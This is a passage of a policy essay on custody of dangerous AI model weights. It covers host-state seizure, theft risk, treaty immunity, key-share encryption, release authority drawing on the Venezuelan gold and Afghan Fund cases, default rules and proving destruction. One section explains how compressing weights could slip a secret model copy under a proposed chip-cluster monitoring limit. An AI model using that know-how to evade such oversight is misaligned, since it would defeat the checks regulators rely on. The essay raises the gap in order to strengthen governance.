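None of these proposals would create a depository for dangerous AI models that already exist. Anyone creating one would have to write most of its rules from scratch, with the uranium bank as the closest precedent.

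### The host state

Some government controls the land, the police and the electricity supply wherever a depository's servers are located. The IAEA's uranium in Kazakhstan is legally immune from search and confiscation, but Kazakhstan provides the guards. Kazakhstan has little reason to seize the uranium, since it is already the world's largest producer and would damage its reputation for a modest amount of reactor fuel. A government hosting an AI depository might gain a great deal by seizing an advanced model.

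Acheson and Lilienthal's committee wanted to spread the authority's plants among many countries, so that no government could get far ahead of the others by seizing the plants on its territory. It also expected a seizure to give other countries warning, because the government would still need time to make bombs. Neither safeguard works for usable model weights. Putting copies in several countries gives each host a complete model, and a host could start running its copy the day it seized it.

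Among the AI proposals, Belfield's would put the joint project's computers in the United States, protected by American security agencies. This would probably keep out thieves, but the allies would have to trust the United States. Abecassis and colleagues want their project to rely as little as possible on computers that are foreign-owned or in non-member countries, because the owner could tamper with a model or cut off access. They think better hardware security might eventually reduce this risk.

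Scher and colleagues mention that countries could place important AI infrastructure in third countries, which could confiscate or destroy it if the owner left the agreement. This would deter withdrawal, but only if each owner believed its host was neutral and would not act on a pretext.

Estonia found a partial answer for its own data. It wanted copies of essential government databases, including the land, population and pension registers, kept abroad in case an invasion or cyberattack destroyed the originals. In June 2017 it signed a treaty with Luxembourg, which houses the copies in a state-run data centre. Luxembourg's officials may not enter the Estonian server rooms without Estonia's permission, and the equipment and data are immune from search and seizure. Journalists call the site a data embassy, but it is not an ordinary diplomatic mission, so the two governments used the treaty to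 give it similar protection.

A depository could use the same kind of treaty, with the immunity belonging to the international body instead of to one country. This would protect it well against a lawsuit or a local prosecutor, but less well against a government prepared to break the treaty. Iranian students occupied the American embassy in Tehran in November 1979 with their government's support, and Iran did not release the hostages when the International Court of Justice ruled against it the next year. Estonia also had less reason to fear theft than a depository for dangerous models would, because it chose an ally with no obvious use for data such as its land register. Its main concern was losing the data.

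Encryption would help more than immunity if officials in other countries held the shares of the key. The depository could then safely keep a second encrypted copy in another country, so a hostile host could not destroy the only one. The Statute's rule against concentrating material in one place therefore makes sense for AI if applied to the key shares. The host regains its power whenever the depository decrypts a model for testing, so tests should be short and take place in a country that no likely user of the model controls.

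### One target for thieves

A depository would gather the most dangerous models in one place, where a single burglary could release all of them. Whether this is worse than leaving them with their developers depends on how much harm each additional release would add.

Suppose ten developers each hold one dangerous model, and each has a 3 per cent chance of a leak per year. The chance that at least one model leaks in a given year is 26 per cent. Now suppose a depository takes all ten and the developers keep no usable copies. If each leaked model adds the same harm, the depository is safer only if its own yearly risk is below 3 per cent. But if the first leak does most of the harm, because one model is enough to help someone design a virus, the depository is safer at any risk below 26 per cent.

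If the developers keep usable copies, the depository only adds to the risk, as any extra copy does. The depository is therefore worth building mainly to replace the developers' storage.

A depository could probably achieve better security than AI companies do. Belfield writes that resisting a hostile state involves intrusive background checks, limits on foreign travel, windowless rooms and a ban on personal devices. AI companies would find these conditions hard to accept because they slow research and drive away staff. A depository does no research and could impose them from the first day.

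Hiring would be harder, because member states would expect to see their own citizens on the staff. Belfield recalls Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee with British citizenship who was perhaps the most important Soviet spy in the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Several of the other spies were American, so hiring only Americans would not have kept spies out. It is safer to assume that the depository will employ a spy at some point and to ensure that no employee can decrypt anything.

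### Giving up an advantage

The nuclear record most strongly supports the objection that states will not surrender something that puts them ahead. The United States would not give up its bombs before controls were in place, and the Soviet Union would not accept controls that left it behind. Countries with plutonium programmes wanted to be able to withdraw their plutonium easily. Allies also have reason to be cautious. Britain and Canada contributed research and scientists to the Manhattan Project, but Belfield notes that the United States denied them access to the bomb after the war.

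Part of the reply is that a deposit need not give rivals anything. Baruch's authority would have run the nuclear plants itself and learned how they worked, whereas a depository could keep encrypted weights for years without learning anything about the model. The depositor would lose the use of the model but would not have to share it. Two rivals could also deposit comparable models on the same day so neither had to go first, though they would need a way to agree on which models were comparable.

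Incentives can also help persuade countries to make deposits. Iran shipped its uranium because it wanted relief from sanctions. Belfield proposes letting countries import advanced chips only if they accept the international agency's safeguards. Access to chips could also depend on making deposits, but this would have little effect on the United States, whose companies design most of the chips, and China is trying to make its own.

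These replies do not seem strong enough for a government's best model. Belfield ranks an allied project ahead of a purely national or private one for legitimacy, safety and keeping the peace, but last for feasibility. That project would let its members use what they built, so a depository that forbids use would require its members to give up more. Scher and colleagues say that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist. A depository could more plausibly start with models that their developers have given up on, such as GPT-6.1 Astra, because the owner would lose little and the custodian could practise.

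### Secret copies

A depositor can hand over a model and secretly keep a copy. Whistleblowers and inspections of the developer would help to find the copy, as with a divided key.

An international agreement could also monitor the chips needed to run a secret copy of a model. Scher and colleagues would require any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 processors to be kept in a declared, monitored facility. A trillion-parameter model needs at least 25 H100s, so anyone secretly running a copy of one would also need an illegal cluster.

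But this check is easy to evade. If the owner compresses the weights to half their size, they fit on 13 processors, three fewer than the limit. Scher and colleagues chose the limit to prevent secret training, which would take about two years to reach the banned level on 16 H100s. They measure the limit by calculation speed. A limit meant to catch secret copies would also have to count memory and be much lower, but Scher and colleagues already expect clusters of fewer than 100 chips to be difficult to find.

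The agreement's special inspections would not close the gap either. They require the consent of every member of the executive council, which at first would consist of the United States and China. Either country could therefore block an inspection of its own laboratories, though the other's intelligence services would continue to monitor them.

A deposit would still be of some use against cheating. If inspectors or a whistleblower found a suspicious file, the depository could compare it with the deposited model and determine whether it was a copy, even if someone had compressed or slightly retrained it. Under a rule like the one Acheson and Lilienthal's committee wanted for uranium plants, a match would prove a violation, whatever the copy was for.

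## Who may order release, and what happens when no one can

A custodian that hands over an artifact only on a valid order has to be able to recognise one. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used the term "rule of recognition" for the test by which a country's officials decide what counts as law. A custody agreement needs a similar rule on a smaller scale. Like an escrow contract, the agreement should name the authority that can order release and a way to confirm its orders. It also has to state what form an order takes and which body takes over if a government abolishes that authority.

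### Legitimacy across borders

People are more likely to accept an order as legitimate if the body that issues it has legal authority, hears those affected, publishes its reasons and allows someone else to review the decision. Within one country, an ordinary court case usually meets all of these conditions. When the harm can cross borders, an order may meet only some of them. Suppose an American court orders a developer to publish a model, and criminals use it to attack hospitals in Brazil. The court had authority under American law, but it heard nobody in Brazil before issuing the order.

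International bodies can have the same defect. In October 2001, a committee of the UN Security Council listed the Saudi businessman Yassin Kadi as an associate of al-Qaeda, and the European Union froze his assets. The Security Council can bind every UN member, but in 2008 the European Court of Justice annulled the European freeze against Kadi because nobody had shown him the evidence or let him answer it. A local court could likewise forbid a custodian in Europe to comply with an international agency's order.

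Under the Espoo Convention of 1991, a government planning something like a power station near a border must notify neighbouring countries and let their residents comment. It must take the comments into account, but the neighbours cannot veto the project. A similar rule would suit a decision to release a model, though hearing everyone affected would be hard because nearly every country could count as a neighbour. If each had a veto, release would probably never happen.

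Publishing reasons can also defeat the purpose of custody, since a full explanation of why an attack on encryption is dangerous might reveal the attack. British courts handle a similar problem in national security cases with closed hearings, where a security-cleared lawyer represents the excluded person. The lawyer generally can't discuss the secret evidence with that person after seeing it, so a closed hearing is a poor substitute for a normal one, though better than none.

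Review is useful only if it comes before an irreversible step, so the custodian should wait for appeals to finish before it publishes or destroys an artifact. It can immediately obey an order to keep holding the artifact.

### Venezuela's gold

The Bank of England holds about 31 tonnes of gold for Venezuela's central bank. For more than seven years, it has had to deal with a dispute in which two rival boards each claimed the right to give the Bank instructions.

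The UK Supreme Court's judgment in *“Maduro Board” of the Central Bank of Venezuela v “Guaidó Board”* (Lloyd-Jones, 2021) traces the dispute to the presidential election of May 2018. Nicolás Maduro claimed victory, but Britain considered the vote deeply flawed and on 4 February 2019 recognised Juan Guaidó, the president of the National Assembly, as interim president until Venezuela could hold credible elections. Guaidó appointed his own board of the central bank that July, although Maduro's appointees were still running the bank in Caracas.

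Maduro's board sued the Bank of England in May 2020 for refusing its instructions on the gold, then worth about $1.95 billion. Five days later, the Bank made a stakeholder application, in which a holder with conflicting instructions asks the court whose to follow. The judge suspended the claim against the Bank and let the two boards argue with each other, while the Bank kept the gold and did not have to decide who was president of Venezuela.

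The court did not want to decide that either. Under the "one voice" principle, English judges accept the British government's statement about which foreign leaders it recognises. But the statement in this case left room for argument, and the case went through five main rulings.

| Date | Court | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| 2 July 2020 | Commercial Court | Britain recognises Guaidó, and the court cannot question his appointments |
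| 5 October 2020 | Court of Appeal | Britain may also recognise Maduro as the person actually exercising power, so the court should ask the government |
| 20 December 2021 | Supreme Court | Britain recognises Guaidó, and does not recognise Maduro for any purpose; the Commercial Court must decide whether Venezuelan judgments against Guaidó's appointments have effect in England |
| 29 July 2022 | Commercial Court | They do not |
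| 30 June 2023 | Court of Appeal | Upholds that ruling and sends the case back to settle what happens next |

Venezuela's highest court had repeatedly declared Guaidó's appointments void, but its judgments had no force in England, where Venezuela's gold was held. Linklaters' *Acts by Guaidó during his interim Venezuelan presidency* explains that the English courts disregarded the judgments because they were based on the premise that Guaidó was not president, which contradicted the British government's position. The Commercial Court judge also found that the Venezuelan proceedings had been unfair.

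Guaidó's board won in 2022 but did not get the gold. The judge refused the wider declarations it wanted and allowed Maduro's board to appeal, according to Fountain Court's *Permission to appeal granted and relief denied in Venezuela gold dispute* (2022). The opposition then dissolved Guaidó's interim government, and from 5 January 2023 Britain recognised neither man as president. The Court of Appeal held that this change did not undo what Guaidó had done earlier, but did not decide who could give instructions in future.

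American forces captured Maduro in January 2026, and Delcy Rodríguez became interim president. In August her government and the opposition agreed to seek the gold together to pay for rebuilding after two earthquakes (Euronews' *Venezuela seeks return of 31 tonnes of gold worth €4bn*, 2026). The next month the Financial Times reported that they were close to a deal to move the gold to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Under the deal, Rodríguez's government would gain legal control of the gold and could borrow against it, but could not sell it immediately. The Bank of England told Reuters that it could not act until a court ruled on who had authority over the account, and that the parties would have to ask for that ruling (The Jerusalem Post's *Venezuela seeks to transfer disputed UK gold reserves to New York*).

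Rodríguez publicly demanded the gold in October. On 27 November, with the gold still in London, the ruling party announced that a senior British official would visit within days to work on releasing it, according to La Verdad's *Alto funcionario británico vendrá al país en los “próximos días”* (2026).

The Bank has done well as a custodian by keeping the gold and refusing doubtful orders. The delay, which lasted through a pandemic and an economic collapse, has harmed ordinary Venezuelans. By September 2026 the gold was worth about $4 billion, twice as much as when the case began, but an AI model held for that long would lose most of its value.

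The case also suggests that a custody agreement for AI should name a court to decide between rival authorities and specify whether an agreement between the rivals is enough for release. An American developer could face a smaller dispute of this sort if a federal agency ordered it to hand over a model and a state court forbade the transfer. Choosing a court is much harder for an international depository, because a national court may follow its own government's foreign policy, as the English courts did.

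### The Afghan Fund

Governments can also give the property to a new body that manages it while no one is recognised as having authority over it. When the Taliban took Kabul in August 2021, Afghanistan's central bank had about $7 billion at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. The US government blocked the money in February 2022 and set aside half to benefit the Afghan people. It left the other half in place while relatives of victims of the September 11 attacks pursued claims to it in court.

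That September, the United States and Switzerland helped set up the Fund for the Afghan People, a Geneva foundation, to hold $3.5 billion. The money is in an account at the Bank for International Settlements in Basel, which serves central banks. The Fund began with four trustees: Anwar ul-Haq Ahady, a former Afghan finance minister and central bank governor; Shah Mehrabi, an economics professor and member of the central bank's governing council; a US Treasury official; and a Swiss diplomat. All four must agree to a payment, so any one of them can block it, just as any holder can block the use of a key that requires all its holders.

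The trustees may pay for such things as electricity imports, new banknotes and Afghanistan's debts to international lenders. They are supposed to keep the rest for the central bank. The US Treasury has said it would not support returning money to the central bank until the bank was free of political interference, had adequate controls against money laundering and terrorist financing, and had accepted an outside monitor.

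By early 2025 the Fund had grown to nearly $4 billion with interest. It had hired auditors and adopted procedures but had paid for nothing that directly helped Afghans. Its defenders can reply that it has protected the reserves from the Taliban, a large part of its purpose. But Afghanistan has been desperately poor throughout, and no Afghan public body chose the trustees.

The design is still useful because it lets the trustees approve small payments now and leave the return of the whole sum until there is a recognised government. Trustees of a dangerous AI model could similarly approve a safety test without deciding whether to release the model. But a unanimity rule would make even these small decisions difficult. It also matters who judges whether the conditions for return have been met. Russia recognised the Taliban government in July 2025, but this did not release the money, because Russia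 has no say in the Fund.

### Four default rules

If no valid order comes by the deadline, the custodian can keep the artifact, return it to the depositor, destroy it or publish it. The choice affects how hard the parties try to reach a decision before the deadline.

Suppose a developer has deposited a model, and a regulator must agree to any release. The best settlement they can reach is limited access for vetted users, which is worth 3 to the developer and 3 to the regulator. If the model is returned by default when the deadline passes without a decision, and its return is worth 5 to the developer, the developer gains 2 by rejecting every proposal until then. Even if a court might first order the model's destruction, worth 0 to the developer, stalling is still the better choice whenever the chance of no ruling is above 60 per cent, since 0.6 × 5 = 3.

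The other values in this table are also illustrative.

| Default | Worth to developer | Worth to regulator | Who gains by stalling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue holding | 1 | 4 | The regulator |
| Return to developer | 5 | 0 | The developer |
| Destroy | 0 | 5 | The regulator |
| Publish | 1 | −10 | Neither |

Continuing to hold the model favours whoever is content with the present situation, even though it seems neutral. Here that is the regulator, because the model is locked up. If the developer were the custodian and could use the model internally, the same rule might be worth 5 to the developer, and the developer would be the one with a reason to stall. A custodian that earns a yearly fee also benefits from an indefinite hold. Repeated delays in destroying smallpox virus and repeated renewals of secrecy orders suggest that such holds can last for decades.

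Property held in custody is usually returned to the depositor, who normally owns it. Returning a dangerous model, however, rewards the party that most wants it released. Destroying the model favours those who fear it, though less than the table implies if the developer can train another one.

Publication is worse than the settlement for both parties, but it gives the developer a strong bargaining position, because the regulator has so much to lose that it might accept almost any terms before the deadline. Publication may also harm millions of people outside the negotiation. If the depositor is a scientist who wants to publish, as Fouchier did with his flu paper, stalling could be the easiest way to do so.

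Automatic destruction or publication also makes a missed deadline irreversible. A deadline can pass for reasons unrelated to the artifact, such as the 43-day US government shutdown in autumn 2025. If an agency had missed its deadline because it could not meet during the shutdown, the artifact would have been destroyed or published without anyone deciding that it should be.

### Remedies for stalling

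One remedy is to end the hold unless a group votes to renew it, so that supporters of the hold have to keep making their case. The European Union used such a rule for about €210 billion of Russian central-bank assets that it froze after the invasion of Ukraine. All 27 member states had to renew the sanctions every six months, so a single government could have released the money by refusing. In December 2025 the EU adopted a longer-lasting ban on returning the money, under an emergency power that does not require unanimity. Requiring a majority is safer than requiring unanimity, but under either rule, a developer that gets the model back when renewal fails has an incentive to stall and will vote against renewal.

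Another remedy is a fee that rises with delay. If the developer pays 0.1 in the first month and the fee doubles every month, it has paid 1.5 after four months and 3.1 after five, which is more than the 2 it gains by stalling. But the fee has to be large compared with the model's value, which the developer has a strong incentive to understate. A fee that troubles a small company may be trivial to one worth a trillion dollars. If the regulator also has to pay, taxpayers bear the cost of its delay.

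The parties could also agree on a default that neither of them wants. The legal scholars Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner called such terms penalty defaults in 1989. Congress tried one in 2011, when it threatened automatic cuts to military and domestic spending unless a bipartisan committee agreed on a plan to reduce the deficit. The committee failed to agree, and the cuts began in March 2013. A default that everyone dislikes may still take effect, so it must be tolerable.

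A better version for AI might send the case to a small panel, drawn by lot from a list agreed at the time of deposit. Each party would submit a final proposal, and the panel would have to choose one. Suppose the developer proposes return and the regulator proposes destruction, and each values winning at 5 and losing at 0. If each has an even chance, going to the panel is worth 2.5 to each on average, so a settlement worth 3 to each would be better for both. A party that thinks its chance of winning is above 60 per cent will still refuse, but the panel then decides and the delay ends.

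The panel needs an odd number of members, replacements for anyone who falls ill and a fixed date for its decision. The agreement also needs a final default in case the panel fails. In the earlier worked example, releasing the model without learning more was worth −100 and destroying it 0, so destruction would be the right final default once the risk of a leak outweighed the benefit of waiting. It would be better to keep holding the model if the leak risk were much lower or if defenders still needed to study it.

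### Emergency access

Sometimes defenders cannot wait for a release order. Suppose someone attacks hospitals with a method that resembles a recipe held in custody. Engineers may need to see the recipe that day to develop a fix.

The custody agreement should name in advance the organisations that can ask for access, such as a national agency that coordinates responses to cyberattacks. They would have to show evidence of an attack or a rediscovery and explain why they need the artifact itself. A few named engineers would then work at an isolated site, with an independent observer present and everything logged. If the artifact is a model, they might be allowed to ask it only about that attack and to take away only a repair. Access would end after, say, 72 hours unless the ordinary authority extended it.

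British surveillance law has a similar procedure for urgent cases. A minister can issue a warrant immediately, but a judicial commissioner must review it within three working days. If the commissioner rejects it, the surveillance must stop, and the commissioner can order officials to destroy what they collected. Destruction works less well for a recipe, because the engineers will still remember it. Reviewers can still find and punish abuse afterward, so the engineers should know beforehand that a review is certain.

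Letting fewer key holders open the artifact in an emergency also makes it easier to steal. If two shares are enough to open it in an emergency, a thief who obtains two shares can open it at any time.

Adding holders is safer. Suppose each holder has a 70 per cent chance of answering within a few hours and, as in the earlier example, a thief has a 5 per cent chance per year of getting any given share.

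| Threshold | Chance that enough holders answer | Yearly risk of compromise |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 84% | 0.12% |
| 2 of 5 | 97% | 2.3% |
| 3 of 7 | 97% | 0.4% |

Requiring three of seven holders to order a release is as quick as requiring two of five, and the risk of compromise is about a sixth as high. Paying holders to take turns on call could further improve the chance of an answer.

### Funding and liability

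Disputed property can sometimes cover the expense of the dispute. Venezuela's two boards also gave Deutsche Bank conflicting instructions about the proceeds of a gold contract, and the bank transferred roughly $120 million to court-appointed receivers. Stephenson Harwood's *Commodities in Focus Weekly* reports that in 2023 the court allowed payments to Deutsche Bank out of that money. A custodian of model weights could raise money from them only by selling access to the model, which would break the rule against use, so someone else has to pay.

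It makes sense for the developer to pay, but the money should go into a separate fund at the start so that the developer cannot weaken the custodian by withholding a fee. Interim custody without a reliable end can last for decades and become expensive, as it has with used nuclear fuel in the United States. The government charged nuclear utilities for a permanent waste store and promised to begin collecting their used fuel by 31 January 1998. It has never opened the store. The utilities still hold the fuel, and the government has had to pay them more than $10 billion in damages.

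Liability for a leak is harder to arrange because the loss could exceed what any custodian could pay. American nuclear law offers a partial model. Each operator buys $500 million of private insurance per site, and after a larger accident all the operators contribute, up to a total of about $16 billion. AI developers could form a similar pool, which would also give each of them a financial reason to complain about a careless custodian. A custodian should remain fully liable if it deliberately uses the artifact or ignores an order. But if custodians were liable for every loss, even when they weren't at fault, probably nobody competent would take the job.

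### Replacing a custodian

The agreement should define a custodian's failure by events that outsiders can observe, such as a missed deadline for proving that the weights still exist, a refused inspection, insolvency or a sale to an AI developer. It should also name a successor. When an American bank fails, regulators usually try to find a buyer before they announce the closure, often on a Friday, so that customers can use their accounts on Monday. The successor should likewise have its building, staff and clearances ready before the custodian fails.

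The transfer would work as follows:

1. An inspector certifies the failure, and the authority suspends the old custodian's right to act on orders.
2. The key holders refuse to send their shares to the old custodian.
3. The successor collects the encrypted file and confirms that its hash matches the published one.
4. The successor passes a proof that it holds the whole file.
5. Inspectors watch the old custodian destroy its drives.

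If the old custodian secretly keeps a copy of the encrypted file, it still cannot read the copy without the key. A custodian that refuses to give up the file is a bigger problem, so another site should already have an encrypted backup. If a key holder fails, the others can divide the key again, provided enough of them cooperate.

### Proving destruction

An order to destroy the weights should cover the encrypted files, the key shares and any working copies from tests. Under a 3-of-5 threshold, the key cannot be recovered once three holders destroy their shares, but all five should do so in case somebody kept a copy.

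In 2010 Daniele Perito and Gene Tsudik proposed a way to erase a device and verify the erasure. An inspector fills the device's entire memory with random data, then checks that the device still holds all of it. If it does, there is no room left for the old contents. For a two-terabyte drive, the inspector would send two terabytes of random data. The drive might have hidden capacity, so the inspector should also watch the staff shred the drive afterwards.

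Neither step rules out a copy elsewhere. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons had the same difficulty with far bulkier material. By July 2023 it had verified the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, all that its members had declared. Syria had declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but inspectors kept finding signs that the list was incomplete. A certificate of destruction for an AI model should therefore list the drives and key shares that witnesses saw destroyed, give the hash of each file, and state that undeclared copies may exist. The authority should keep the hashes, because an inspector who later finds an identical file will need them to prove what it is.

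Custody of a recipe cannot end this way while anyone remembers the recipe. The custodian can safely end custody and publish the recipe once the systems it attacks are no longer in use and the messages it could expose no longer need to stay secret.
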